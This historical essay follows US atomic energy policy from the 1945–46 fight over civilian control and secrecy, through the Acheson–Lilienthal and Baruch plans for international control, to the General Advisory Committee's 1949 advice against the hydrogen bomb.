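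Members called on representatives, wrote articles and urged supporters to send letters and telegrams. The National WWII Museum lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labour federation, among the groups that backed civilian control. These allies mattered because the scientists numbered only a few thousand and could offer politicians almost no votes themselves.

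Scientists also lobbied for the bill. About two hundred people at Californian institutions, including Oppenheimer, signed a letter as "private citizens" supporting it. Compton had recommended that scientists who spoke on political aspects of the bill make clear that they spoke as citizens. Drueding notes that Compton and his fellow panel members saw no contradiction between this recommendation and the political advice officials invited them to give.

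May's committee narrowed the commission's powers and softened the penalties in late October. By then the bill also faced criticism within the administration. John Snyder, director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, gave Truman an analysis of the bill's faults, including its neglect of peaceful research. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November, according to the American Physical Society, and the Senate never took up the bill.

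### The first McMahon bill

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, then took the initiative as chair of a new Senate special committee on atomic energy. Its eleven members included Johnson, the sponsor of the rival bill, and Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican. McMahon hired Edward Condon, the physicist who had quit Los Alamos over security, as scientific adviser, and the lawyer James Newman as special assistant. Both men attended the hearing of 6 December, where Philip Morrison of Los Alamos testified (U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945). Scientists were the main witnesses and also taught the senators some basic nuclear physics.

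Lawyers turned the scientists' objections into a statute. Newman worked on it with Byron Miller, a lawyer from Snyder's office. The American Institute of Physics lists Miller's surviving drafts in *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946*. Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago, advised the scientists there.

McMahon introduced the bill on 20 December. Under it, full-time civilian commissioners would answer to the President and report every quarter. The commission alone would produce and distribute fissile material. Penalties for disclosure would not exceed those already in the Espionage Act, and any later international agreement would override the law. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that the bill separated "basic scientific information", which anyone could publish, from "related technical information", which the commission could restrict.

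In January the federation's witness, the biochemist Harrison Davies, told McMahon's committee that more than fifteen hundred Manhattan Project scientists and engineers supported the bill. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, objected that the bill provided no formal channel between the commission and the armed forces. But Truman endorsed a civilian commission in a public letter at the end of the month, and on 14 February even the Secretary of War testified in favour of civilian control, though without much enthusiasm.

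### The spy scare and the amendments

Two days later the press reported that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring that had passed on information about the bomb. Igor Gouzenko, a defector from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had revealed it. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, writes that Groves himself leaked the case to the press. Groves was not especially worried by the spying, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important, but he could use the case against opponents of secrecy. He then said that Senate hearings and "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" had given away more in four weeks than had leaked during the war.

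That was false, although few people could have known it. Fuchs and Hall had already spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, under Groves's own security system. An Army codebreaker found the first sign of such a breach in December 1946, four months after the Act became law.

Letters to Congress supporting the McMahon bill dwindled. The spy case was one reason. Others were Stalin's hostile speech on 9 February and his decision to keep troops in Iran past the agreed date in early March. On 12 March Vandenberg proposed a military liaison board that could examine all matters before the commission. The commission would have to consult the board on everything the board considered relevant to "the common defense and security".

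The scientists saw this as military control under another name. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, met in Washington with General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, who favoured limits on the military's role. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness and Vandenberg reworded the amendment to cover only military applications. The committee accepted it on 2 April, with McMahon abstaining. Some scientists thought Hogness could have got more. The liaison committee could still decide for itself which matters counted as military.

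That April the same committee also rewrote the bill's section on information, changing its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The first bill had left information open unless the commission restricted it, but the new version made it secret unless the commission released it. The spy scare accounts for much of this change, but Quist adds that basic science had proved hard to separate from technical information. For example, the measurement of carbon that Fermi reluctantly withheld in 1940 was both a fact of nuclear physics and a guide to building a reactor.

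The scientists hardly fought the new secrecy clause. Wellerstein explains that their movement had lost momentum and that they now wanted any law that kept the military from running everything. Many also cared more about the plan for international control that government advisers had drafted that winter. Federation leaders did not press their objections, and the Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June.

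The bill met more opposition in the House. Representative J. Parnell Thomas publicised an investigation into alleged subversion at Oak Ridge while the bill awaited debate. On 20 July the House passed it by 265 votes to 79 with 71 amendments, one of which put a military representative on the commission. According to *Time*, senators led by Vandenberg made the House drop that provision when the two chambers negotiated a common text. But the House won FBI checks on everyone with access to secret data, and the death penalty for some disclosures. Truman signed the Act on 1 August.

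### The three texts compared

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | First McMahon bill, December 1945 | Final Act, August 1946 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who commands | Part-time commission; full-time administrator and deputy | Full-time civilian commission | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| Military's role | Officers could hold the two top posts | No formal role | Liaison committee with a route of appeal to the President; an officer heads the weapons division |
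| Secrecy | Commission sets the rules; up to 10 years for a breach, 30 with intent to endanger US interests | Basic science open, technical information restricted; Espionage Act penalties | Secret unless released; up to death for disclosure with intent to injure the United States |
| Fissile material | Commission takes custody; government ownership not required | Commission is sole producer and distributor | Commission owns all of it |

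The scientists feared that private monopolies would obstruct research, and their preferred bill controlled fissile material more strictly than the Army's. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) was stricter still. Researchers could borrow the material but never own it, and no borrower could have enough for a bomb. The commission also owned every plant that could make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. *Issues in Science and Technology* criticises this monopoly for shutting private companies out of nuclear power until Congress loosened it in 1954.

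The Act left the military with more than a liaison role. If the liaison committee objected to one of the commission's actions, the Secretary of War or of the Navy could take the dispute to the President. In June the scientists had been alarmed to hear of a House amendment that would let the President authorise the armed forces to make atomic weapons themselves. Drueding counts the exclusion of "military participation" among the scientists' successes in the final negotiations, but the signed Act still gave the President that power.

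### Restricted data

Congress created a category called restricted data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using it to generate power. Information in these fields is secret from the moment it exists until officials release it. Lawyers later called it "born secret" or "born classified". The rule also covers information produced outside the government, so a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home from published textbooks would have produced restricted data. Wellerstein thinks the rule is probably unconstitutional. He explains that its drafters gave little thought to private discoveries because the government already controlled almost the whole field.

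He also judges the result much worse than May–Johnson, under which officials would have classified nuclear documents like other military documents. He is right about the breadth of the secrecy, but May–Johnson's penalties would have applied more widely. Breaking any security regulation could have meant ten years in prison. The Act punished people for disclosing restricted data only if they intended to harm the United States or help another country, or had reason to believe the information would be used that way. A merely careless physicist was therefore safer under the Act, although he had less idea of what he could publish.

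Newman and Miller, who had helped write the law, were among its sharpest critics. In a passage that Quist quotes, they compared its rules on information to "the practice of magic among the most primitive of tribes", in which guards surrounded an idol that no attendant could see in full.

The Act also banned exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. The ban conflicted with the postwar collaboration that Roosevelt had promised Churchill at Hyde Park, and it strained relations with Britain. It did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb three years later.

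### The new commission

Truman chose David Lilienthal to chair the Atomic Energy Commission. Lilienthal had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, and hoped for a fairly open programme with a large peaceful side. The commission held its first meeting in November 1946 and adopted the Army's declassification system. It took over the laboratories and factories on 1 January 1947.

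The Act also gave scientists a permanent advisory role. It set up the General Advisory Committee (GAC), nine civilians whom the President appointed to advise the commission on scientific and technical matters. The committee had to meet at least four times a year and chose its own chairman. Its members had guaranteed access that Bohr and Szilard never had, but the commission was free to ignore their advice. The GAC later opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb and was overruled.

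Hewlett and Duncan describe the commission's first six years as an "inexorable shift" from hopes for the peaceful atom to weapons. By 1952 it had a nuclear arsenal and a much larger set of factories. It was also paying for the research of hundreds of nuclear scientists in their own laboratories, which May–Johnson's critics would have welcomed. In the Act's first section, Congress had already put public welfare and world peace second to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". But the Soviet bomb and the Korean War would probably have pushed an agency under any of the three texts in the same direction. Physical custody of the weapons also passed to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb, in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, notes that they held nearly all the weapons from Eisenhower's presidency onward, although only the President could authorise their use.

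Some campaigners suffered for their success. The FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities investigated federation members and leaked allegations of communist sympathies. The House committee accused Condon of associating with spies. It never proved anything, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career. Drueding finds that the movement began to police itself, telling members in memos to separate political opinion from scientific fact, and that it had more or less shut down by 1950.

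### Who decided the outcome

Historians disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve. The National WWII Museum quotes a legal scholar who judged in 1948 that they were "a major political factor in the formulation of atomic energy legislation". The American Physical Society goes further, crediting their campaign with shaping half a century of science in government. Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), the standard history of the movement, follows the scientists' work almost day by day. Drueding relies on the book but complains that Smith is too uncritical of the people she describes.

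Other accounts give more weight to politicians and lawyers. Wellerstein portrays McMahon as an ambitious newcomer who saw a chance to make atomic energy his issue. *Time* credited Vandenberg's group with keeping the commission civilian. Atomic Insights, in *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, uses Miller's own 1948 history of the law to show the influence of Senator Eugene Millikin. Millikin spoke for ninety minutes in the final negotiations to defend the Senate's patent rules.

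The scientists' influence seems to have been greatest in October and November 1945. Groves had expected Congress to pass his bill more or less as it stood, and May had allowed one day of hearings. The protests delayed the bill long enough for Snyder and McMahon, who had their own reasons for wanting a different one, to act. The scientists then helped write the replacement. After February 1946 they were mostly defending it, and their best result, the rewording of Vandenberg's amendment, depended on Eisenhower.

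The scientists had more success on civilian control than on secrecy. *Time* reported in *All Over Again* that the senators all agreed the United States should keep the secret of the bomb, even though scientists kept telling them there was no secret to keep. The senators were divided only over whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. The scientists could win that argument because many senators already agreed with them, but they had almost no allies in Congress on secrecy.

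## The Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international control, 1946

While Congress argued over who would run the American nuclear programme, the State Department had to decide what to offer other countries. In December 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes went to Moscow, where Stalin agreed that the United Nations should set up an Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) to study international control. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. On security matters, the commission answered to the Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) traces this provision to the Soviet side at the Moscow meeting.

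Byrnes had only a rough plan for the commission, which Vannevar Bush had sketched in November. Under Bush's plan, countries would first share basic science and then admit inspectors, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses last. On 7 January Byrnes appointed a committee to prepare a better one. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired it, and the other members were Bush, James Conant, General Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Zaidi and Dafoe argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Byrnes also wanted to keep atomic diplomacy inside his own department and away from Congress.

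### The board of consultants

Acheson thought his committee needed technical advice, so it took on a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, then head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, was chairman. The others were Oppenheimer, Chester Barnard of the New Jersey Bell telephone company, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne, an engineer and vice president at General Electric. Groves nearly stopped the board from forming by proposing his own technical advisers instead.

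The board first met on 23 January and finished on 16 March. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) describes nearly full-time work, including visits to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and days of questioning scientists, industrial experts and geologists. At first the five men disagreed widely and expected only to list some options with their strengths and weaknesses. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. They thought that anyone who spent as long on the facts would probably be persuaded as they had been.

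Oppenheimer taught the others working on the plan about atomic energy, then did most of the drafting and brought in many ideas from the scientists' movement. Thomas had been a chemical adviser to the whole Manhattan Project and Winne had worked on it too, but Lilienthal and Barnard had no such experience. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore exaggerate when they write that the others knew very little, if anything, about atomic energy.

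Oppenheimer had almost no other influence on policy that year. He had met Truman in October 1945 and spoken of having blood on his hands. Truman afterwards called him a "cry-baby scientist" and, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, kept him away from policymaking.

### Why the board rejected inspection alone

The board's first argument came from physics. Only the lightest and the heaviest nuclei can release energy on a large scale. Light nuclei do so by fusing, as in the sun, and the board thought nobody would reproduce those conditions on earth in the foreseeable future. Uranium is the only heavy element found in nature that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium cannot do so by itself, but with enough uranium to start the process it can be turned into bomb material. Rich deposits of both occur only in special geological conditions. The board therefore concluded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*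 that a body that controlled these two metals would control atomic energy, at least for "the next decade or two".

The board was too confident about fusion, since the United States exploded a thermonuclear device six years later. Its argument still largely held, because the fission bomb that ignites such a weapon needs uranium or plutonium.

Most people who had thought about control, including Bush, wanted countries to promise not to make bombs and to let inspectors check. The board started with the same idea but gave it up because producing nuclear power and producing bombs involve the same steps until late in the process. An inspector at a reactor would have to establish what its owners meant to do with the plutonium.

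Even accounting for the plutonium would be hard. If a country's reactors made 1,000 kilograms a year and inspectors could measure the output to within 1 percent, 10 kilograms could go missing without anyone being sure of it. That is more than the roughly six kilograms used in the first test device.

The board cited an estimate that one gaseous diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Americans would resent this as much as anyone. The board also doubted that able scientists would take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind and could not look for a process they had never heard of.

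The board considered national rivalry a more serious problem than any of these. If every country could build up its own mines and reactors, each would suspect the others of preparing to break the agreement, which would give it a reason to cheat first. The board concluded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that no inspection agency could withstand this pressure.

### The Atomic Development Authority

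The board therefore proposed to transfer all the dangerous work from countries to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives.

The plan classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material, or making that into a weapon. Countries, universities and companies could do everything else. They could freely use radioactive tracers in medicine. With a licence, they could run small research reactors and, after some years, power stations, using fuel leased from the Authority.

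This arrangement would have made cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out whether its purpose is peaceful. The board called such a violation a "red light" in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. A secret programme would need a mine, a refinery, a reactor or enrichment plant and a weapons laboratory, all of them illegal, and the board thought nobody could hide the whole chain. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court and ask for access.

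The Authority would still have to measure the plutonium in its own plants, with the same 1 percent error. The board expected the error to matter less because an international staff would have no national reason to steal plutonium. It also expected the Authority to recruit better people than a police force could, because the work would include designing reactors and looking for ore. The staff would often carry out inspections in the course of giving engineering advice.

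Nothing could stop a government from seizing the Authority's plants on its own soil. The board admitted that United Nations guards could be little more than a token. It proposed instead to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", keep the stocks small, and choose designs that were hard to convert to weapons work. If a government did seize plants, the other powers would have similar ones within their own borders. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that government would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, and everyone would know what it was doing.

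The plan was meant to give countries a warning and about a year to act on it, but it did not guarantee that anyone would act. Powers with plants could start making bombs too, which would deter an aggressor much as national arsenals later did. A small country without a plant would have to rely on friendly countries.

### Denaturing

The board did not want the Authority to run everything, because it thought a complete monopoly would be hard to live under and would change American industry for the worse. To leave some nuclear power under national control, it needed a fuel that worked in reactors but not in bombs.

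Its solution was denaturing, which the Franck Report had mentioned the year before. The denaturant is another isotope of the same element, so ordinary chemistry cannot remove it. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* the board wrote that denatured uranium-235 and plutonium "do not readily lend themselves to the making of atomic explosives". It acknowledged that a country could remove the denaturant in a plant smaller than Oak Ridge, though still a large and difficult one. It doubted that new weapon designs would make denatured material usable, but did not rule it out. The line between safe and dangerous would therefore need constant review. Even so, the board estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

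Newspaper readers saw the claim more than the qualifications, and the relevant physics was secret. Other scientists and Groves objected that the idea was impractical. After consulting the State Department, Groves called together a group of Manhattan Project scientists. Their statement, which the State Department (1946) released on 9 April, had twelve signatories, including Oppenheimer, Thomas, Arthur Compton, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg.

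The signers still expected denaturing to "play a helpful part", but they said it could not provide adequate safety by itself and that the report had never claimed it could. In some cases, denaturing would not prevent a country from making a bomb but would make the bomb much weaker. Building a plant to remove the denaturant would probably take one to three years. If such a plant already existed, a country might need only months, and it would be unwise to count on even a year's delay.

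The Authority was supposed to spread its enrichment plants among several countries, but a country needs just such a plant to undo the denaturing of uranium. A government that seized the plant on its territory could use it on any denatured uranium it held.

Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 does make it useless for a bomb, so Zaidi and Dafoe are too sweeping when they say that denaturing is not technically possible. Most nuclear power stations now run on uranium with only a few percent of uranium-235. The protection lasts only until someone enriches the fuel again, and enrichment plants are now much smaller than those at Oak Ridge. Denaturing failed more badly with plutonium. The denaturant, plutonium-240, gives off neutrons that tend to start the chain reaction too early, but this only weakens the explosion, and good bomb design reduces the loss. In 1962 the United States successfully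 tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium.

Without denaturing, the Authority could still have owned the mines and the dangerous plants, but everyone else would have had much less left to run. The board had calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor, which made the safe one's fuel, so even with denaturing the Authority would own about half of all nuclear power. If the "safe" reactors were not safe, the Authority would have had to run those too, or supervise them so closely that the old problems of inspection returned.

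### What the board left open

The board was clear that no country would ultimately have legal ownership of atomic weapons, fissile material or the plants to make it, but it was much vaguer about how to get there. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board listed the American assets that would have to be eliminated, transferred to the Authority or matched by counterparts abroad: ore, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the stockpiles of bombs and fissile material, and Los Alamos. It did not say which of the three would happen to the bombs, or when the United States would stop making more. Zaidi and Dafoe think this vagueness was probably deliberate, since some Americans wanted to destroy the bombs and others wanted the United Nations to keep them for policing the world.

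The board insisted that the Authority begin by surveying and controlling raw materials. It left the order of most other steps to negotiation because it thought the schedule might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. It also pointed out that American plants would stay in place throughout the transition, so the United States would be in a favourable position if the agreement collapsed.

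This was a reasonable thing to tell American readers, but to the Soviet government it meant opening its territory to foreign geologists while the United States still had the bomb. The board had treated the schedule as a matter for diplomats to settle after the experts had finished, although it was the main issue for the Soviet Union.

According to Fehner and Gosling, the report also "studiously avoided" the subject of the veto. It contained little about punishment beyond the warning itself.

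### Groves's forecast

The longer the United States could expect to remain the only country with the bomb, the more it would give up under the plan. It would lose very little if other countries were four years from having one, but a generation of superiority if they were twenty years away.

In September 1944 Bush and Conant had advised that other countries could catch up within four years. From November 1945 Groves usually put it at twenty years. He doubted Soviet industry, and in 1948 he compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. He also believed that the United States and its allies could buy up the world's good uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that their joint purchasing trust controlled 97 percent of world uranium output. He thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use its own low-grade ore.

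Because the purchasing programme was secret, Groves could predict a long monopoly without exposing his main reason to criticism. Zaidi and Dafoe find that compartmentalization kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from contesting his view in 1944 and 1945, and that Truman's belief in a long monopoly came directly from Groves. The public trusted Groves because he presumably knew more secrets than anyone else. The board of consultants wrote that the situation would change profoundly in "five to twenty years", a range that covered almost everyone's opinion. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three and a half years after the board's report.

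Groves's secrecy also misled his own side about the monopoly. A military plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs against 17 Soviet cities, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. Even Truman did not know the number until Lilienthal told him in 1947, and it shocked him.

A better forecast of Soviet progress might not have helped international control, however. Some American officers and writers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible information about its progress could have given them the opportunity.

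### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

The State Department released the report in late March as a basis for public discussion. That same month Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a seventy-five-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the UNAEC, with authority to shape the proposal. Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report and brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy. The scientists disliked the appointment but had no effective response, and they had spent much of their energy that spring on the domestic Act.

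On 14 June Baruch presented his plan in New York. He kept the Authority but reduced its role, leaving mining and refining to private industry. He added penalties for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and demanded that no country be able to veto them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a very different treaty.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, 19 June 1946 |
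| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous activities | Authority owns mines and plants | Authority owns or manages the plants most dangerous to security; private firms mine and refine | No international ownership |
| American bombs | To be given up at an unstated point in the transition | To be given up in stages as control takes effect | Destroyed within three months of the treaty's start |
| Response to violations | Warning gives other countries time to act | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment" | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
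| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Each government asked the other to move first. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the beginning and American disarmament near the end. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium and the state of its research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could effectively inspect Soviet laboratories. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think the Soviet government offered Gromyko's plan as propaganda and did not expect the United States to accept it.

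### The scientific committee and the vote

The veto soon dominated the talks. French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to steer them towards technical questions, where agreement looked more likely, and the UNAEC set up a Scientific and Technical Committee with members from each delegation. The committee's report, *Report of the Chairman of the Scientific and Technical Committee* (1946), is dated 27 September.

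The committee worked largely from published material such as the Smyth report, and it confirmed the physics behind the American plan. As far as anyone knew, uranium and thorium were the only raw materials for nuclear fuel, and peaceful and military work were closely related. The committee found nothing in the available scientific facts to suggest that effective control was technologically unfeasible, and the Soviet member agreed. The UN Atomic Energy Commission later adopted the committee's conclusions in its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946).

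This was the only substantial agreement the two sides reached on control, and it was narrow. The committee did not choose between ownership and inspection, or say what should happen first. A scientist could accept that control was feasible and still think his own government should refuse it.

Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, seems to have been in roughly that position. He wrote in 1946 that any international agency would probably be American in practice. But on 12 October he warned Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov and Lavrentii Beria that the Soviet case looked weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", and in November he approved Molotov's proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The historian David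 Holloway, who describes these exchanges in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, cautions that they do not show that Stalin wanted an agreement. Skobeltsyn's letter apparently changed Soviet diplomats' statements but not the terms their government would accept.

Baruch pressed for a vote at the end of December. Ten of the commission's twelve members supported his proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. In June 1947 Gromyko presented a fuller Soviet control plan, which *Time* described as "cut from old cloth". The commission reported a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the first Soviet test.

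### Why the plan failed

Faults in the design explain little of the plan's failure. Denaturing was a mistake, but American critics made more of it than Soviet diplomats did, and the Soviet member of the scientific committee accepted that control was feasible. The open schedule was a more serious fault. *Pravda* attacked Baruch's plan for letting the United States go on making bombs through most of the transition, and the same objection applied to the report. But a better schedule is hard to imagine. If the Americans disarmed first, they would have no assurance about Soviet research, and if the Soviet Union opened up first, it would reveal the locations of mines and laboratories that American bombers could then target.

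Baruch's changes, particularly his attack on the veto, get more of the blame because they made the plan easier to reject. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out at the time that attacking the veto gained him nothing, since if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, up to war, and no vote in the Security Council would stop them. But Baruch had told the American public that his position on the veto was essential, and he then found it hard to compromise.

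But Baruch's additions were probably not the main obstacle, because the Soviet government never asked for the original plan, which had been public since March. Its own proposals of November 1946 and June 1947 offered inspection under the Security Council and left mines and reactors in national hands, which was the system the board had judged unworkable. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or the stages. The United States was withdrawing its armies from Europe and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops there.

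That leaves a conflict of interests, for which the evidence is strong. Stalin had given the bomb top priority ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko reflected forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) likewise concludes that neither side would compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe add that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack and let in foreigners, whom Stalin did not want in the country at all. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it.

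Zaidi and Dafoe also describe American policymaking as muddled. Byrnes was protecting his department, Truman was placating Congress, and Baruch wanted a plan with his own name on it. Hardly anyone knew how many bombs there were. Yet they doubt that clearer thinking would have been enough. They can imagine success only in a very different world, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. They acknowledge that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Their confidence about Stalin therefore rests on thinner evidence than their account of American policy.

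Oppenheimer reached a similar view sooner than most. By mid-1947 he had decided that the Soviet Union would not agree to effective control, and he went to see Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor at the UNAEC, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks.

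## The General Advisory Committee, the hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing, 1949–1954

When Oppenheimer gave up on the United Nations talks in 1947, he was already chairing the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee (GAC). For more than two years the committee mostly helped the commission make more and better atomic bombs. In October 1949 the GAC advised against building the hydrogen bomb, and less than five years later the commission declared Oppenheimer unfit to see its secrets.

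### The question after the Soviet test

In September 1949 an American aircraft over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Many politicians had forgotten, or had never heard, the scientists' forecasts that the Soviet Union would take four or five years to build a bomb, and they wanted a response to the test.

Physicists called the hydrogen bomb the Super, and at first they planned to fuel it with deuterium, a heavy isotope of hydrogen. By 1944 they feared that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to ignite, so they expected to add tritium, a still heavier isotope that ignites more easily. Making tritium in a reactor uses up neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs. Work on the Super was slow after the war. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the debate, cites Teller's recollection that three senior physicists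 spent a combined total of about eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949.

On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, called for an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the atomic bomb. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists at Berkeley, travelled to Washington and warned Senator McMahon that the Soviet Union might be ahead. Their evidence was thin. They noted that Pyotr Kapitza, a leading Soviet physicist, was an expert on light elements, and reasoned that a country behind in atomic bombs would want to skip to the next weapon.

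The commission called the GAC to a special meeting and sent it a list of questions on 21 October. Some were technical, such as what money, facilities and scientific talent the Super would require. The commission also asked nontechnical questions, including whether the United States would clearly use a Super if it had one, and whether the weapon would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs.

Eight of the nine members met in Washington on the last weekend of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. The committee heard from diplomats, physicists and generals, including Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought the weapon's main value would be "psychological".

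Several members had not made up their minds. Oppenheimer had written to James Conant a week earlier that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Conant opposed the weapon outright on moral grounds. On the Saturday, according to Lilienthal's diary, the physicist Isidor Rabi disagreed with Conant, and Fermi thought one had to explore the weapon and could decide later whether to use it. By Sunday all eight opposed an all-out effort. Lilienthal believed that without Conant the committee might well have favoured one.

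### The report of 30 October 1949

Much of what the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended would have given the United States more nuclear weapons. It was dissatisfied with the production of fissile material and asked for urgent studies of new plants and low-grade ores. It wanted more work on tactical atomic weapons, for use against forces in the field. It also supported the "booster", a fission bomb in which a small amount of deuterium and tritium fuses and releases neutrons that split more of the bomb's fissile material.

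The committee then explained that nobody could be sure a design for the Super worked without building and exploding it, which might take many tests. The members nonetheless thought "an imaginative and concerted attack" had "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. Designers could then make the bomb as large as an aircraft or ship could carry by adding deuterium.

The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy. Blast spreads through a volume, so the radius of damage grows roughly as the cube root of the energy, and the area as the two-thirds power. A bomb with a hundred to a thousand times the energy therefore destroys about 20 to 100 times the area, which are the figures the committee's majority used.

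In December, Lee DuBridge, a committee member and president of the California Institute of Technology, used the same rule to estimate whether the Super was worth the resources. Each Super would need as much fissile material as four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take reactor time that could have produced four more. Building one would therefore mean giving up eight atomic bombs, but it would take about thirty to do the same damage to any realistic target. After allowing for other costs, he thought the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed.

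All eight members hoped that nobody would develop the weapon, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them (Conant, Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Oliver Buckley, Hartley Rowe and Cyril Smith) wanted to renounce it unconditionally. In a separate statement, which Conant wrote, they argued that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage and that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide". They also argued that if the Soviet Union built and used a Super, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with atomic bombs, and that by holding back it could set "by example some limitations on the totality of war".

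Fermi and Rabi used even stronger language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more cautious. They wanted the President to declare that starting such a programme was wrong and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

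The pledge would have been much easier to verify than the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. If nobody could trust a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and other countries could detect the test from outside, no inspector would have had to enter the Soviet Union. The United States had just detected an ordinary atomic test this way. But the pledge could not have stopped secret calculations or preparations that fell short of a test. Fermi and Rabi relied on the American stock of atomic bombs to deter anyone from breaking it.

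Galison and Bernstein find a gap in this argument. Both groups thought atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet Super, yet Fermi and Rabi implied that the United States should build its own if the Soviet Union refused the pledge. They did not explain why it would then need one. The American government never proposed the pledge to Moscow, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered.

### Truman's decision

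On 9 November the five commissioners sent Truman a joint memorandum, *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (Lilienthal, 1949). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against developing the Super at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about international control, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean feared that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a monopoly and alarm Western Europe. Lilienthal replied that the Super would not make the country stronger and that Americans already relied too much on atomic weapons as a cheap form of security.

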